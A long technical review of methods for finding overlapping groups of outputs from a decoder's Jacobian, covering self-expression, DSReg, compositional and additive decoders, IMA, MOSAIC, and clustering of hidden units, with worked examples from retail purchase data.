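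### Comparisons that would isolate the Jacobian

The groups did better than random labels, which shows that the groups contain information about the products. It doesn't show that this information comes from the Jacobian or that self-expression is a good way to extract it. Four more comparisons would help to test these two claims separately.

The simplest baseline is to cluster outputs by their correlations. Suppose half of each output's variance comes from the linear effect of a single latent, and the other half is independent noise. Two outputs with the same latent then have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, while outputs with unrelated latents have a correlation of zero. With enough data, the groups are obvious without a decoder. The latents in El Bouchattaoui's simulation influence one another, so the groups would be less distinct, but clustering by correlation might still work well. For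 the purchase data, comparing this baseline with the Jacobian should show whether the Jacobian avoids grouping products just because large firms buy more of everything.

A second comparison would keep the trained decoder's gradients but replace self-expression with k-means or with clustering by cosine similarity. In the disjoint simulation, the ideal gradients in a group all point in the same or opposite directions, so the absolute cosine is 1 within groups and 0 between them, and self-expression has little advantage. It should do better when each group has several latents and the network has mixed the latents of different groups, because the groups' subspaces are then independent but not perpendicular. A simulation with these properties would test whether self-expression improves on the simpler clustering methods.

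Running sparse subspace clustering on the raw data would test whether the decoder is needed. Each product's vector would list its purchases across customers and weeks. If the resulting groups matched the labels as well as the decoder's groups do, the neural network would be unnecessary for finding them. If the decoder's groups matched better, one likely reason would be that its outputs are free of the noise in individual purchases.

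An untrained network would be useful mainly for checking the scores. A decoder with random weights has learned nothing about the products, so clustering its gradients should score no better than chance. Unlike El Bouchattaoui's random labels, this baseline could use the same clustering steps and number of groups as the trained network.

The thesis also argues that the method improves on single-parent decoding and anchor features, but it includes no experiment with a model that uses either. The sparse VAE would be a natural model to compare against, since its masks give overlapping groups directly.

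### Publication and replication

El Bouchattaoui posted the thesis online on 4 December 2025. El Bouchattaoui, Tami and colleagues had already published methods from two of its other chapters in *Causal Contrastive Learning for Counterfactual Regression Over Time* (2024) and *Causal Dynamic Variational Autoencoder for Counterfactual Regression in Longitudinal Data* (2025). As of December 2026, the Jacobian method appears to have no later publication, public code or independent replication.

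Yao and colleagues have released the code for LEAP, so other researchers could try to repeat the simulations without building the network from scratch. They would still have to choose the missing settings and decide how to generate data with the groups the thesis describes.

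## Other ways of finding groups in a Jacobian

Self-expression can find a block of outputs even if the model has mixed the latents behind it. But it can't distinguish between two rotated versions of the latents, because rotations preserve the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them. The overlapping groups depend on which version is chosen. Other conditions on the same matrix can determine the individual latents, or at least blocks of them.

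| Condition | Requirement | Does the six-output decoder meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct supports | No two latents affect exactly the same set of outputs. | Yes |
| Separate blocks | At each latent point, each output responds to at most one block of latents. | Yes, with blocks $\{z_1,z_2\}$ and $\{z_3,z_4\}$ |
| Additivity | Latents in different blocks don't change each other's effects. | Yes, even with one latent per block |
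| Orthogonality | The rows of the Jacobian are perpendicular. | No |

### Distinct supports

Much of the work on zeros in the Jacobian comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent latent variables from nonlinear mixtures. In 2022, Zheng, Ng and Zhang introduced a condition called structural sparsity. One version requires each latent to be the only common parent of some set of outputs. Three outputs with the parents $\{z_1,z_2\}$, $\{z_1,z_3\}$ and $\{z_2,z_3\}$ satisfy it, although none of them is an anchor feature. The condition fails if one latent affects every output. For example, if firm size affects the sales of every product, no set of products can have roofing work as its only common parent.

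*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition called Structural Diversity. It requires only that no two latents affect exactly the same set of outputs, or in El Bouchattaoui's terms, that no two overlapping groups are identical. Firm size can then affect every product, as long as at least one product doesn't depend on roofing work.

DSReg starts from a trained encoder and needs no decoder. The encoder is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict its own representation of the next observation instead of reconstructing the data. The theory assumes that the true latents are independent standard normal variables, each with a correlation of $\rho$ between one step and the next. The degree-$n$ polynomial part of a function of the latents then has a correlation of $\rho^n$ between steps, so linear functions are the easiest to predict. An encoder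 with normally distributed outputs that reaches the best possible training loss therefore returns the true latents up to a rotation. The distribution of the latents can't determine which rotation, because independent standard normal variables remain independent and standard normal when rotated.

DSReg searches for the rotation that gives the Jacobian the fewest nonzero entries, counting an entry as zero only if the derivative is zero at almost every latent point. The main theorem is that this recovers the true latents, up to order and sign, if Structural Diversity holds and derivatives don't cancel. No cancellation means that, for each output, no fixed weighted sum of its nonzero partial derivatives is zero almost everywhere, unless all the weights are zero.

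The proof compares any set of mixed latents with the true ones. Without cancellation, a mixture affects every output that any of its ingredients affects. Because a rotation is invertible, we can match each mixture with one of its ingredients, using each latent only once. Replacing the mixtures with these ingredients never adds nonzero entries, and it must remove at least one. To see why, suppose it removed none, and take a latent whose set of outputs does not strictly contain the set of any other latent in the mixtures. The other ingredients of its matched mixture could affect only outputs in that set, so they would have to affect all of them, which would violate Structural Diversity.

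DSReg's criterion and self-expression give different results on the decoder $(z_1,\ z_1^2,\ z_2,\ z_2^2)$. When the latents are independent and standard normal, self-expression with a constant $C$ gives no links, as we saw with $z_1$ and $z_1^2$. The Jacobian has four nonzero entries, and any rotation that mixes the latents raises this to eight. DSReg's criterion therefore keeps the original latents, which give the correct groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$.

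DSReg can fail when outputs are linear. An output such as $z_1+z_2$ always violates the no-cancellation condition, because its two derivatives are constants and their difference is zero. The decoder $(z_1+z_2,\ z_1-z_2,\ z_1)$ satisfies Structural Diversity, but its Jacobian has five nonzero entries with the original latents and only four with the rescaled sum and difference as latents, so the criterion gives the wrong latents. Self-expression still links all three outputs. For the six-output decoder, which also has linear outputs, counting nonzero entries does give the original latents, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

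Zheng and colleagues tested how much nonlinearity the method needs by blending linear and nonlinear outputs. With purely linear outputs, the method returned mixed latents. They measured recovery as the average correlation between each true latent and its recovered match, which passed 0.9 once the nonlinear share was about 10% and levelled off by about 35%.

DSReg estimates the Jacobian from data. For each chosen point, it takes the nearest neighbours in the latent space and regresses the differences in their outputs on the differences in their latents. The slopes estimate the local Jacobian. This requires more neighbours than latents, and the DSReg paper recommends 1.5 times as many. An analyst with a trained decoder could compute the Jacobian by automatic differentiation instead.

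Counting nonzero entries is impractical for large problems, so DSReg minimises the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. Moran and colleagues mention an earlier method by Rhodes and Lee that also puts an $\ell_1$ penalty on a decoder's Jacobian, but during training. DSReg only rotates the latents of a finished network, so any zeros it finds come from the network and the data, not from a penalty on the network's weights.

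On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes with six latents, the rotation raised the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.92 over twenty runs. A linear fit could explain 0.86 of the true latents' variance both before and after, because a rotation loses no information. With encoders trained on two other sets of images, the correlation rose from about 0.6 to 0.96. Rotations based only on the latents, such as principal component analysis (PCA), left them about as mixed as before. Another sparsity criterion, applied to the same estimated Jacobians of the coloured shapes, reached a correlation of 0.76.

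Two limitations matter for purchase data. One is that trained networks have small derivatives instead of exact zeros. A second theorem allows for this by counting only entries above a threshold, but the tolerance can be small. For the outputs $z_1+\sin z_2$ and $z_2+\sin z_2$, the paper's constants guarantee approximate recovery only if the errors in the Jacobian are below about 0.05. The other is that rotating standardised, uncorrelated latents always gives uncorrelated latents, so if roofing and bathroom work are correlated, no such rotation can recover them exactly. DSReg still improved recovery in tests with correlated factors in the training data, but all of its tests used simulated or rendered data.

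### Blocks of latents

For pictures of several objects, the latents can be grouped more coarsely, into one block per object that covers its position, colour, size and so on. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) calls a decoder compositional if, at every latent point, each pixel responds to at most one block. With the pixels in a suitable order, the Jacobian then consists of separate blocks, one per object.

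They also need a condition that stops one block from containing two objects. Let $J_S$ be the columns of the Jacobian for a set of outputs $S$. A decoder is irreducible if, whenever we split the outputs of one block into two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$,

$$\operatorname{rank}(J_{S_1\cup S_2}) < \operatorname{rank}(J_{S_1})+\operatorname{rank}(J_{S_2}).$$

If the ranks of the two sets of gradients add up to the rank of all the gradients together, the two sets span independent subspaces. This is the same independence that guarantees self-expression makes no false links. In the first block of the six-output decoder, the three gradients have rank 2, and any split gives one set of rank 1 and one of rank 2. These ranks add up to 3 rather than 2, so the block can't be divided.

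The theorem assumes that the true decoder is compositional, irreducible and smoothly invertible. If a learned encoder is also smoothly invertible, and its inverse is compositional, then each learned block is an invertible function of exactly one true block. If a learned block covered parts of two objects, it would have to leave some of their information to other blocks, because otherwise there would be too little capacity for the rest of the scene. Some pixel would then depend on two blocks, which compositionality rules out. The theorem allows the latents to correlate in any way, which suits retail data better than DSReg's assumption of independent latents. But it assumes noiseless outputs, and the analyst must choose the number and size of the blocks in advance.

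Brady and colleagues allow a pixel's block to change from scene to scene, since objects move. But a pixel can't switch between objects if the derivatives are continuous and every combination of latent values is possible, as the theorem's setting suggests. While a pixel responds to object 1, it can't respond to object 2, so moving object 2 slightly changes neither the pixel nor its derivatives. By continuity, the same is true however far object 2 moves. So a pixel that ever responds to object 1 can never respond to object 2. An output such as $\max(z_1,z_2)$ can switch between latents only because it has a kink. For smooth decoders, the groups of outputs are fixed, which is what an analyst of products would want. Moran and colleagues say of their own method that fixed dependencies make sense for genes, which mean the same thing in every sample, but not for pixels.

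To measure how far a decoder is from compositional, Brady and colleagues use a contrast, a quantity that is zero exactly when the decoder is compositional. A sum with this property is

$$\sum_j\ \sum_{a<b}\ \Big\|\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial z_a}\Big\|\,\Big\|\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial z_b}\Big\|,$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are blocks of latents. Each term is zero unless output $j$ responds to both blocks. In experiments on synthetic data, models that reconstructed well and had a low contrast recovered the true blocks. Existing object-centric models also came closer to recovering the blocks when they were closer to being compositional and invertible.

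The work gloves from earlier sections, with output $z_2+z_3$, respond to both blocks of the decoder, so they raise the contrast from 0 to 1. A penalty on the contrast would push the decoder to drop one of the two responses, even if customers do buy gloves for both kinds of work. The gloves add nothing to the self-expression error, however, because their gradient is the sum of two others.

The rank condition keeps the duplicated products, with outputs $z_1,z_1,z_2,z_2,z_1+z_2,z_1+z_2$, in one block, because every way of dividing these six outputs fails the test for independence. Self-expression with the $\ell_1$ norm splits them into three pairs. Like self-expression with exact rebuilding, the rank condition doesn't depend on which version of the latents the model uses, because an invertible linear change of the latents leaves every rank the same. But it is as sensitive to bridges as the shared-parent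 rule, so the gloves would join all seven outputs into one indivisible set.

### Second derivatives and interactions

Additive decoders, which Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues studied in 2023, let an output depend on several blocks as long as the effects add up:

$$f(z)=\sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B).$$

Work gloves for roofing and bathroom jobs fit this form if each kind of work adds to sales by the same amount whatever the level of the other. If $z_k$ and $z_l$ are in different blocks, the derivative with respect to $z_k$ does not change with $z_l$, so

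$$\frac{\partial^2 f_j}{\partial z_k\,\partial z_l}=0$$

for every output $j$. With ten latents in ten separate blocks, this gives 45 second derivatives to check per output.

These second derivatives detect interactions, where one latent changes the effect of another. The outputs $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1z_2$ both have the gradient $(1,1)$ at the point $(1,1)$, so no method that uses only the Jacobian at that point can distinguish them. Checking which Jacobian entries are zero at every latent point doesn't distinguish them either, because both outputs depend on both latents. But raising $z_2$ from 1 to 2 doubles the effect of $z_1$ on the product and doesn't change its effect on the sum. The second derivative measures this change, and is 1 for the product and 0 for the sum.

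Jacobians at several points do contain the same information, since the product's gradient varies and the sum's doesn't, but self-expression with a constant $C$ doesn't use it directly. With independent standard normal latents, the two approaches give opposite results on two simple decoders:

| Outputs | Self-expression with constant $C$ | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1,\ z_2,\ z_1+z_2$ | Links all three outputs | Allow $z_1$ and $z_2$ to be in separate blocks |
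| $z_1,\ z_2,\ z_1z_2$ | Gives no links | Require $z_1$ and $z_2$ to be in the same block |

Both answers in the first row are valid because the methods define a group differently. Self-expression groups outputs with linearly related gradients, while second derivatives group latents that interact. The outputs that depend on each block of interacting latents form a group, and these groups can overlap.

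A linear decoder's second derivatives are all zero, so it is additive in every version of its latents, and we can't use additivity to choose among them. Like DSReg, this approach needs some nonlinearity, whereas self-expression is easiest when the relations are exactly linear.

### Perpendicular rows

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA), which Gresele and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares the Jacobian's rows instead of its columns. Row $k$ shows how all the outputs respond to latent $k$. IMA prefers latents whose rows are perpendicular at almost every latent point, so that each latent moves the outputs in a direction of its own. With $J_k$ for row $k$, its contrast is

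$$\sum_k \log\|J_k\| - \tfrac12\log\det(JJ^{\top}).$$

The square root of the determinant is the volume of the box whose edges are the rows. For edges of given lengths, the volume is largest when the edges are perpendicular, and then it equals the product of their lengths. The contrast is therefore never negative, and is zero only when the rows are perpendicular.

This condition doesn't require any zeros in the Jacobian. Polar coordinates are an example. With a radius $r$ and an angle $\theta$ as latents and $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$ as outputs, the Jacobian is

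$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & \sin\theta\\ -r\sin\theta & r\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows have a dot product of zero at every point, but both outputs depend on both latents. IMA accepts these latents, DSReg can't separate them because they affect the same outputs, and the shared-parent rule puts both outputs in one group. Self-expression links nothing at any single point with $r>0$, because neither column is a multiple of the other. At $r=0$, one column is zero and is therefore a multiple of the other.

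In the six-output decoder, the rows for $z_1$ and $z_2$ have a dot product of 1, so the original latents have a nonzero IMA contrast of $\log(4/3)\approx0.29$. IMA instead selects the rescaled sum and difference of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and of $z_3$ and $z_4$. These latents make the rows perpendicular, but each block of the Jacobian then has five nonzero entries instead of four. DSReg's criterion and IMA therefore select different latents for the same decoder, but self-expression finds the same two groups with either set of latents.

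IMA might not even separate the two blocks here. After the change, each block has one row of length $\sqrt3$ and one of length 1. Two perpendicular rows of equal length stay perpendicular when rotated, so latents that mix the long row of one block with the long row of the other satisfy IMA equally well. The shared-parent rule would then merge the blocks. The problem disappears if the rows all have different lengths, as they usually would in a trained network. Zheng and colleagues point out that neither distinct supports nor orthogonality implies the other, and leave open which one recovers the latents better from the same estimated Jacobians.

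Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, applied the IMA contrast to a much larger problem. They trained normalizing flows, which are invertible networks with as many latents as outputs, on small photographs of faces. The flows had 2,352 outputs (28 by 28 pixels in three colours). Their penalty uses one randomly chosen row of the Jacobian per image at each step, and training with it takes about 2.5 times as long as training an ordinary flow. After training, they rank the latents by how much the images vary along each one, so they call the models entropy-ordered flows.

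They then compared the Jacobians of separately trained networks to see which latents reappeared. For each pair of latents, they squared the cosine of the angle between the directions in which the two latents move the image, averaged the result over images, and counted a match if the average was at least 0.5.

| Model | Latents reproduced between runs | Average share of the image a latent affects | Share for the most local latent |
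|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with the IMA penalty | 121 | 20% | 3% |
| Ordinary flow | 0 | 41% | 37% |
| Best VAE | 16 of 32 | 37% | 28% |
| PCA | 653 | 47% | 30% |

The share in the last two columns is based on an effective number of pixels, which gives less weight to pixels that barely respond. A random direction would have a share of 48%. With longer training, the number of reproduced latents rose from 121 to 154.

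The IMA penalty doesn't reward zeros, so the small shares are a real finding about these networks. For instance, one latent mostly changed the direction of the eyes. The result also doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, since networks trained on images whose pixels were all shuffled in the same way learned matching features. An analyst could read overlapping groups of outputs from the large entries in each row.

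However, PCA shows that perpendicular rows alone don't produce such groups. Its rows are exactly perpendicular, yet its latents affect almost as much of the image as random directions do. A nearly orthogonal Jacobian also isn't enough to make the latents reproducible. A weak penalty removed most of the contrast, but only about four latents then reappeared between runs. A very strong penalty pushed the flow towards a linear map and reduced the number again. The amount of local structure may also be specific to faces, where eyes and mouths are in fixed positions.

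### One function per latent

*MOSAIC* uses an additive decoder with one latent per block. Its purpose is to explain unnamed latents through the named measurements they affect, which is close to El Bouchattaoui's purpose.

Training has two stages. In the first, a VAE for time series learns the latents with an ordinary, dense decoder. It also receives a label for each period, such as whether a molecule is folded or unfolded, and the differences between these regimes help identify the latents. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and a sum of small networks, one per latent, replaces the decoder.

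A penalty makes each latent's influence (the size of the difference between its contributions at $+1$ and $-1$) concentrate on a few outputs. The penalty is the entropy of the outputs' shares of the latent's total influence, which is zero if one output has all the influence and largest if every output has the same amount. Penalising the length of the vector of influences can instead spread the influence out. If a latent has a total influence of 1, the length is 1 when a single output has it all but only 0.1 when 100 outputs share it equally.

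A latent's main effect is the effect it has by itself after averaging over the other latents. By the supporting theorem, if the latents are independent, the additive decoder with the smallest squared error recovers every main effect exactly, even when the true decoder has interactions.

The largest test used 420,000 simulated observations of 30 outputs from six latents. The score is based on the three latents that differ most between regimes, and measures whether the three outputs most influenced by each latent really depend on it. *MOSAIC* scored 0.98. TDRL, a comparison model with a dense decoder, scored 0 when its influences were measured by the average absolute entries of its Jacobian. This was mainly because the score requires the top three outputs to have at least half of a latent's influence. Keeping only the three largest entries for each latent raised TDRL's score to 0.44. This is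 a useful test of reading groups directly from a finished decoder's Jacobian, though it favours *MOSAIC*'s additive model because the simulated outputs were also additive.

Adding interactions of the form $\alpha\tanh(z_az_b)$ shows how much this matters:

| Interaction strength $\alpha$ | Correlation with the true latents | Score for the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
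| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The encoder still finds the latents fairly well, but the groups of outputs get much worse. Finding the groups also takes far more data than finding the latents. The score for the groups was 0.07 with 1,500 observations, 0.50 with 15,000, and 0.83 with 150,000.

On simulations of a folding RNA molecule, the latent most associated with unfolding mainly affected the flexible loop. On average, 88% of the eight measurements it affected most were in the loop, compared with 63% for TDRL and 75% for a sparse version of PCA. On a protein, 30 of the 40 most affected measurements were in the region of interest, compared with 27 for the best sparse PCA. The model also identified the expected group of variables in all 12 runs on solar wind, ocean temperatures, a chemical plant and a simulated fusion reactor. These runs are weaker evidence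 for the method, because two simple linear methods did equally well on three of the four datasets.

Two pairs of outputs show where this approach and self-expression disagree, again with independent standard normal latents:

| Outputs | Self-expression with constant $C$ | Additive influence |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_1^2/2$ and $z_1-z_1^2/2$ | No link | Both have an influence of 2 from $z_1$ |
| $z_1z_2$ and a second copy of it | A link, with a coefficient of 1 | No influence from either latent |

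In the first pair, the product of the derivatives averages to zero, but both outputs rise by 2 as $z_1$ goes from $-1$ to $1$. In the second pair, the gradients are identical at every point, so self-expression can reconstruct each gradient from the other. The additive decoder can't represent either output. If two products sell only when a firm has roofing and bathroom work at the same time, self-expression would group them, but an additive model could leave them out.

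## What the groups show about the inside of a network

The groups that self-expression finds among a decoder's outputs describe only the function from latents to outputs. An analyst needs a further premise about the latents to conclude that each group has its own latent variables, about the hidden layers to conclude that the network computes each group separately, and about the customers to conclude that the products in a group share a cause in the world.

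### Changing the latent coordinates

Suppose we replace the latents $z$ with new ones $u$, where $z=\varphi(u)$ and $\varphi$ is smooth with a smooth inverse. The decoder becomes $f(\varphi(u))$ and can produce exactly the same outputs as before. By the chain rule, its Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{new}}(u) = M(u)\,J(\varphi(u)), \qquad M_{ak} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial u_a}.$$

At each point, the same invertible matrix $M$ multiplies every gradient. If $J=JC$, then $J_{\text{new}} = MJ = MJC = J_{\text{new}}C$, so the old coefficients still rebuild the new gradients exactly. This holds for linear changes of latents and also for curved ones, where $M$ varies from point to point.

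An exact constant $C$ exists only if every output is a fixed weighted sum of the others plus a constant. This condition doesn't involve the latents, so exact self-expression can't be used to choose one set of latents over another.

For example, if the outputs are $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1+z_2$, changing the latents to $u_1=z_1$ and $u_2=z_2+z_1^2$ changes the gradients to $(1,0)$, $(-2u_1,1)$ and $(1-2u_1,1)$. The third is still the sum of the first two. But the second output, which depended only on $z_2$, now depends on both latents, and its gradient is perpendicular to the first gradient only where $u_1=0$.

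How much survives depends on the kind of change:

| Change of latents | Exact relations between gradients | Pattern of zeros | Lengths and angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering or flipping signs | Kept | Kept, with rows reordered | Kept |
| Rescaling each latent separately | Kept | Kept | Changed |
| Rotation | Kept | Usually changed | Kept |
| Any smooth invertible change | Kept | Usually changed | Usually changed |

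The penalised solution depends on lengths and angles, because the rebuilding error becomes $\|M(J-JC)\|_F^2$ and $M$ can enlarge some errors while shrinking others. Even a change of units can alter the angles. The gradients of $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$ are perpendicular, but if we write $z_1=10u_1$, they become $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, which are only 11 degrees apart. Gradients from different shared-parent groups stay perpendicular under a change of units, because they have no nonzero rows in common.

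### Two latents with a correlation of 0.9

A VAE may well change the latents during training. Its usual prior makes the latents uncorrelated, with variance one, whether or not the real causes are. Suppose roofing work $z_1$ and bathroom work $z_2$ each have variance one and a correlation of 0.9, and four products have expected sales of $z_1$, $2z_1$, $z_2$ and $2z_2$. These could be tiles, battens, taps and pipes. The model can match the prior by whitening the latents, which means replacing them with uncorrelated combinations of variance one. One way is

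$$z_1=u_1,\qquad z_2=0.9\,u_1+0.436\,u_2.$$

| Output | Gradient with the true latents | Gradient with the whitened latents |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles, $z_1$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Battens, $2z_1$ | $(2,0)$ | $(2,0)$ |
| Taps, $z_2$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0.9,\ 0.436)$ |
| Pipes, $2z_2$ | $(0,2)$ | $(1.8,\ 0.872)$ |

The two pairs of products have gradients 90 degrees apart with the true latents and about 26 degrees apart with the whitened ones. The dot product of the whitened gradients for tiles and taps is 0.9, which is also the covariance of their expected sales. This is no coincidence. If $z=Au$ and the new latents are white, then $AA^{\top}$ is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the old ones, so for a linear decoder

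$$J_{\text{new}}^{\top}J_{\text{new}} = J^{\top}\Sigma J = \operatorname{Cov}(x).$$

The gradients then contain the same information as the covariances, so the penalised method reduces to regression in this case. This also weakens an apparent advantage of the Jacobian. With the true latents, the Jacobian separates products that respond to the same kind of work from products that sell together only because large firms buy more of everything, but the correlation between the two kinds of work reappears in the gradients when the latents are whitened.

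Exact self-expression still gives the right groups. In both versions, the gradient for battens is twice the gradient for tiles, so each can be written in terms of the other without using the gradients for taps or pipes. The shared-parent rule wrongly puts all four products in one group because $u_1$ affects them all. Rotating the whitened latents wouldn't help, because the gradients for tiles and taps would still have a dot product of 0.9, which is possible only if some latent affects both.

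Errors in the gradients do more damage after whitening. Suppose all gradients have length one and an error turns the gradient for tiles by 5 degrees towards the gradient for taps. Exact rebuilding then gives the wrong group a total weight of 0.09 with the true latents and 0.20 with the whitened ones. The earlier condition for ruling out false links requires the incoherence to be below the in-radius. The in-radius is 1 in both versions, but whitening raises the incoherence from 0 to 0.9, which reduces the margin from 1 to 0.1.

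### What it takes to identify the latents

Zheng and colleagues distinguish two levels of identifiability. A model identifies the latents linearly if the learned latents are an unknown invertible linear mixture of the true ones. It identifies them individually if each learned latent is one true latent, up to its sign. Their example is a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one learned latent mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it moves both objects, even if the model predicts the scene perfectly.

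Some methods for separating mixtures into individual latents use extra information such as a time index or class label. Others restrict the decoder, use paired views of the same scene, or use experiments that change one latent at a time. LEAP, the model in El Bouchattaoui's experiments, uses extra information. When its assumptions hold, it identifies the latents up to their order and a separate invertible change of scale for each one. According to the table of changes, this fixes the pattern of zeros, and therefore the overlapping groups, but not the angles.

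In the thesis's closing chapter, El Bouchattaoui notes that researchers rarely design decoders to be unaffected by changes to the latents that their theorems don't rule out. For example, rotating the latents doesn't change the Jacobian penalty, but rescaling them individually does, and LEAP's theorem doesn't determine their scales.

Even without identifiable latents, an analyst can learn how many dimensions a group's gradients span at a point. This number is the same in all coordinates because $M$ is invertible. In the example, the gradients of tiles and battens span one dimension, so one quantity is enough to explain both. For a linear decoder, if the groups' subspaces are independent and together fill the latent space, we can also choose new latents that give each group its own block. Doing this for the whitened decoder recovers $z_1$ and $z_2$ up to scale.

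But we chose those latents because they make the groups separate. Two correlated causes that each affect two products fit the data as well as two uncorrelated causes, one of which affects all four. We need a further assumption to choose between them.

### The same function from different circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The Jacobian from latents to outputs can't show whether two separate groups of outputs have separate circuits, because two networks that compute the same function have the same Jacobian, even if their hidden layers work differently.

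Two small networks with the outputs $f_1=z_1$ and $f_2=z_2$ are enough to show this:

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $h_1=z_1$ | $h_2=z_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
| Network B | $h_1=z_1+z_2$ | $h_2=z_1-z_2$ | $(h_1+h_2)/2$ | $(h_1-h_2)/2$ |

Networks A and B both have the identity matrix as their Jacobian, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ are in separate groups in each. Deleting a hidden unit from network A destroys one output and leaves the other intact, while deleting either unit from network B damages both. Conversely, a network could compute two identical outputs through entirely separate hidden units, and they would be in the same group because their gradients are identical.

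The Jacobian of the whole decoder is the product of the Jacobians of its layers. Many different sets of layer Jacobians have the same product, so an analyst has to look at the weights or derivatives between the layers to find circuits.

### Clustering hidden units

The most direct approach treats the network itself as a graph. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, make every neuron a node and use the absolute values of the weights as link strengths. They apply spectral clustering, as El Bouchattaoui does, but to neurons instead of outputs, usually with 12 clusters. The quality of the result is the normalised cut,

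$$\sum_i \frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the links that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its neurons' degrees. A low value means that few strong links cross between clusters. If we count the latents and outputs as nodes and ask for two clusters, the lowest possible value is 0 for network A and 1 for network B, so this measure does separate the two circuits.

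Some clustering could arise just because a few weights are much larger than the rest. To control for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks. Fully connected networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, were often more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled versions. Six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. But medium-sized classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled versions unless training combined dropout with pruning, which removes small weights.

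These comparisons show that training produces some structure, but it may be weak. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found many networks that were more modular than all 320 shuffled versions of themselves, yet described them as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

It is also unclear whether the clusters correspond to separate computations. Filan and colleagues tested this by training networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one task, the network had to give the last digit of the sum, which should encourage it to process each half separately. In the other, both digits were the same and the network only had to name that digit. Networks trained on addition were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but not in absolute terms.

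Weights have a coordinate problem of their own. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the graph but not the function. Derivatives can avoid some of this, if we normalise them. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, group hidden units by derivatives in two ways. Upstream similarity compares how two units respond to the network's inputs, and downstream similarity compares how they affect its outputs. For a layer $h$ between the input $x$ and the output $y$, with gradients as columns, the two measures are

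$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_x h_i)^{\top}\nabla_x h_j\big]\Big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigg|\mathbb{E}\bigg[\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\bigg]\bigg|.$$

The upstream measure is the absolute value of an entry in the matrix $G=\mathbb{E}[J^{\top}J]$ from earlier sections, with hidden units in place of outputs. When derivatives of opposite sign cancel, it misses the same links that a constant $C$ does. Lange and colleagues also used the covariance of two units' activity as an upstream measure and a second derivative of the training loss as a downstream one. Including a normalised version of each of the four, they had eight measures.

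The analysis covers 249 small networks that recognised handwritten digits with at least 80% accuracy, out of 270 that were trained. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream clusters had little in common. The agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that part isn't evidence of learned structure.

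El Bouchattaoui's groups are upstream groups, meaning that the outputs in each group respond to the same latents. If we applied the same method to a hidden layer, the units in a group would respond to the same things, but they might affect the output quite differently.

Lange and colleagues found that dropout made the clusters much more distinct, although they had expected it to spread each function over many units and so blur the clusters. Dropout apparently had this effect because it turned the units within each cluster into near-copies of each other. Sparse self-expression tends to link near-copies in small sets and split the larger group, as we saw with duplicated products, so it might do badly on networks trained with dropout.

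### The Local Interaction Basis

A network may also spread one feature over many neurons, in which case no clustering of individual neurons will find it. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, therefore change the coordinates of each layer before looking for groups. They work backwards from the last layer and apply two linear steps to each earlier one:

1. They find the principal components of the layer's activations, drop directions that hardly vary and whiten the rest.
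2. They compute the Jacobian from this layer to the next at every data point, stack all these Jacobians into one tall matrix and find its singular vectors. These become the new axes. Directions with almost no effect on the next layer are dropped, and the rest are scaled by the size of their effect.

Whitening leaves the rotation undetermined, and the singular vectors determine it. This gives a layer a standard set of coordinates, which the Jacobian method doesn't provide. These coordinates aren't necessarily the right ones, however. If two features of a layer have a correlation of 0.9, whitening affects them the same way it affected roofing and bathroom work.

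Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients to measure how strongly one feature affects another. This method averages the derivative along a path from zero to the first feature's actual value, then multiplies the average by that value. They then test how many of these interactions the network needs by removing the weakest ones and checking its accuracy.

The method worked best on small networks that classify photographs. It always needed fewer interactions than plain principal components, and about 25 between each pair of layers were enough to keep almost all of the accuracy. In each layer, it found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. In the final layer, this direction alone scored 0.932 as a classifier, compared with 0.946 for the whole network (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Setting it to the average value for the correct label raised accuracy on the original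 ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. This increase is better evidence about a mechanism than any grouping of outputs, because it comes from changing the network's internal state.

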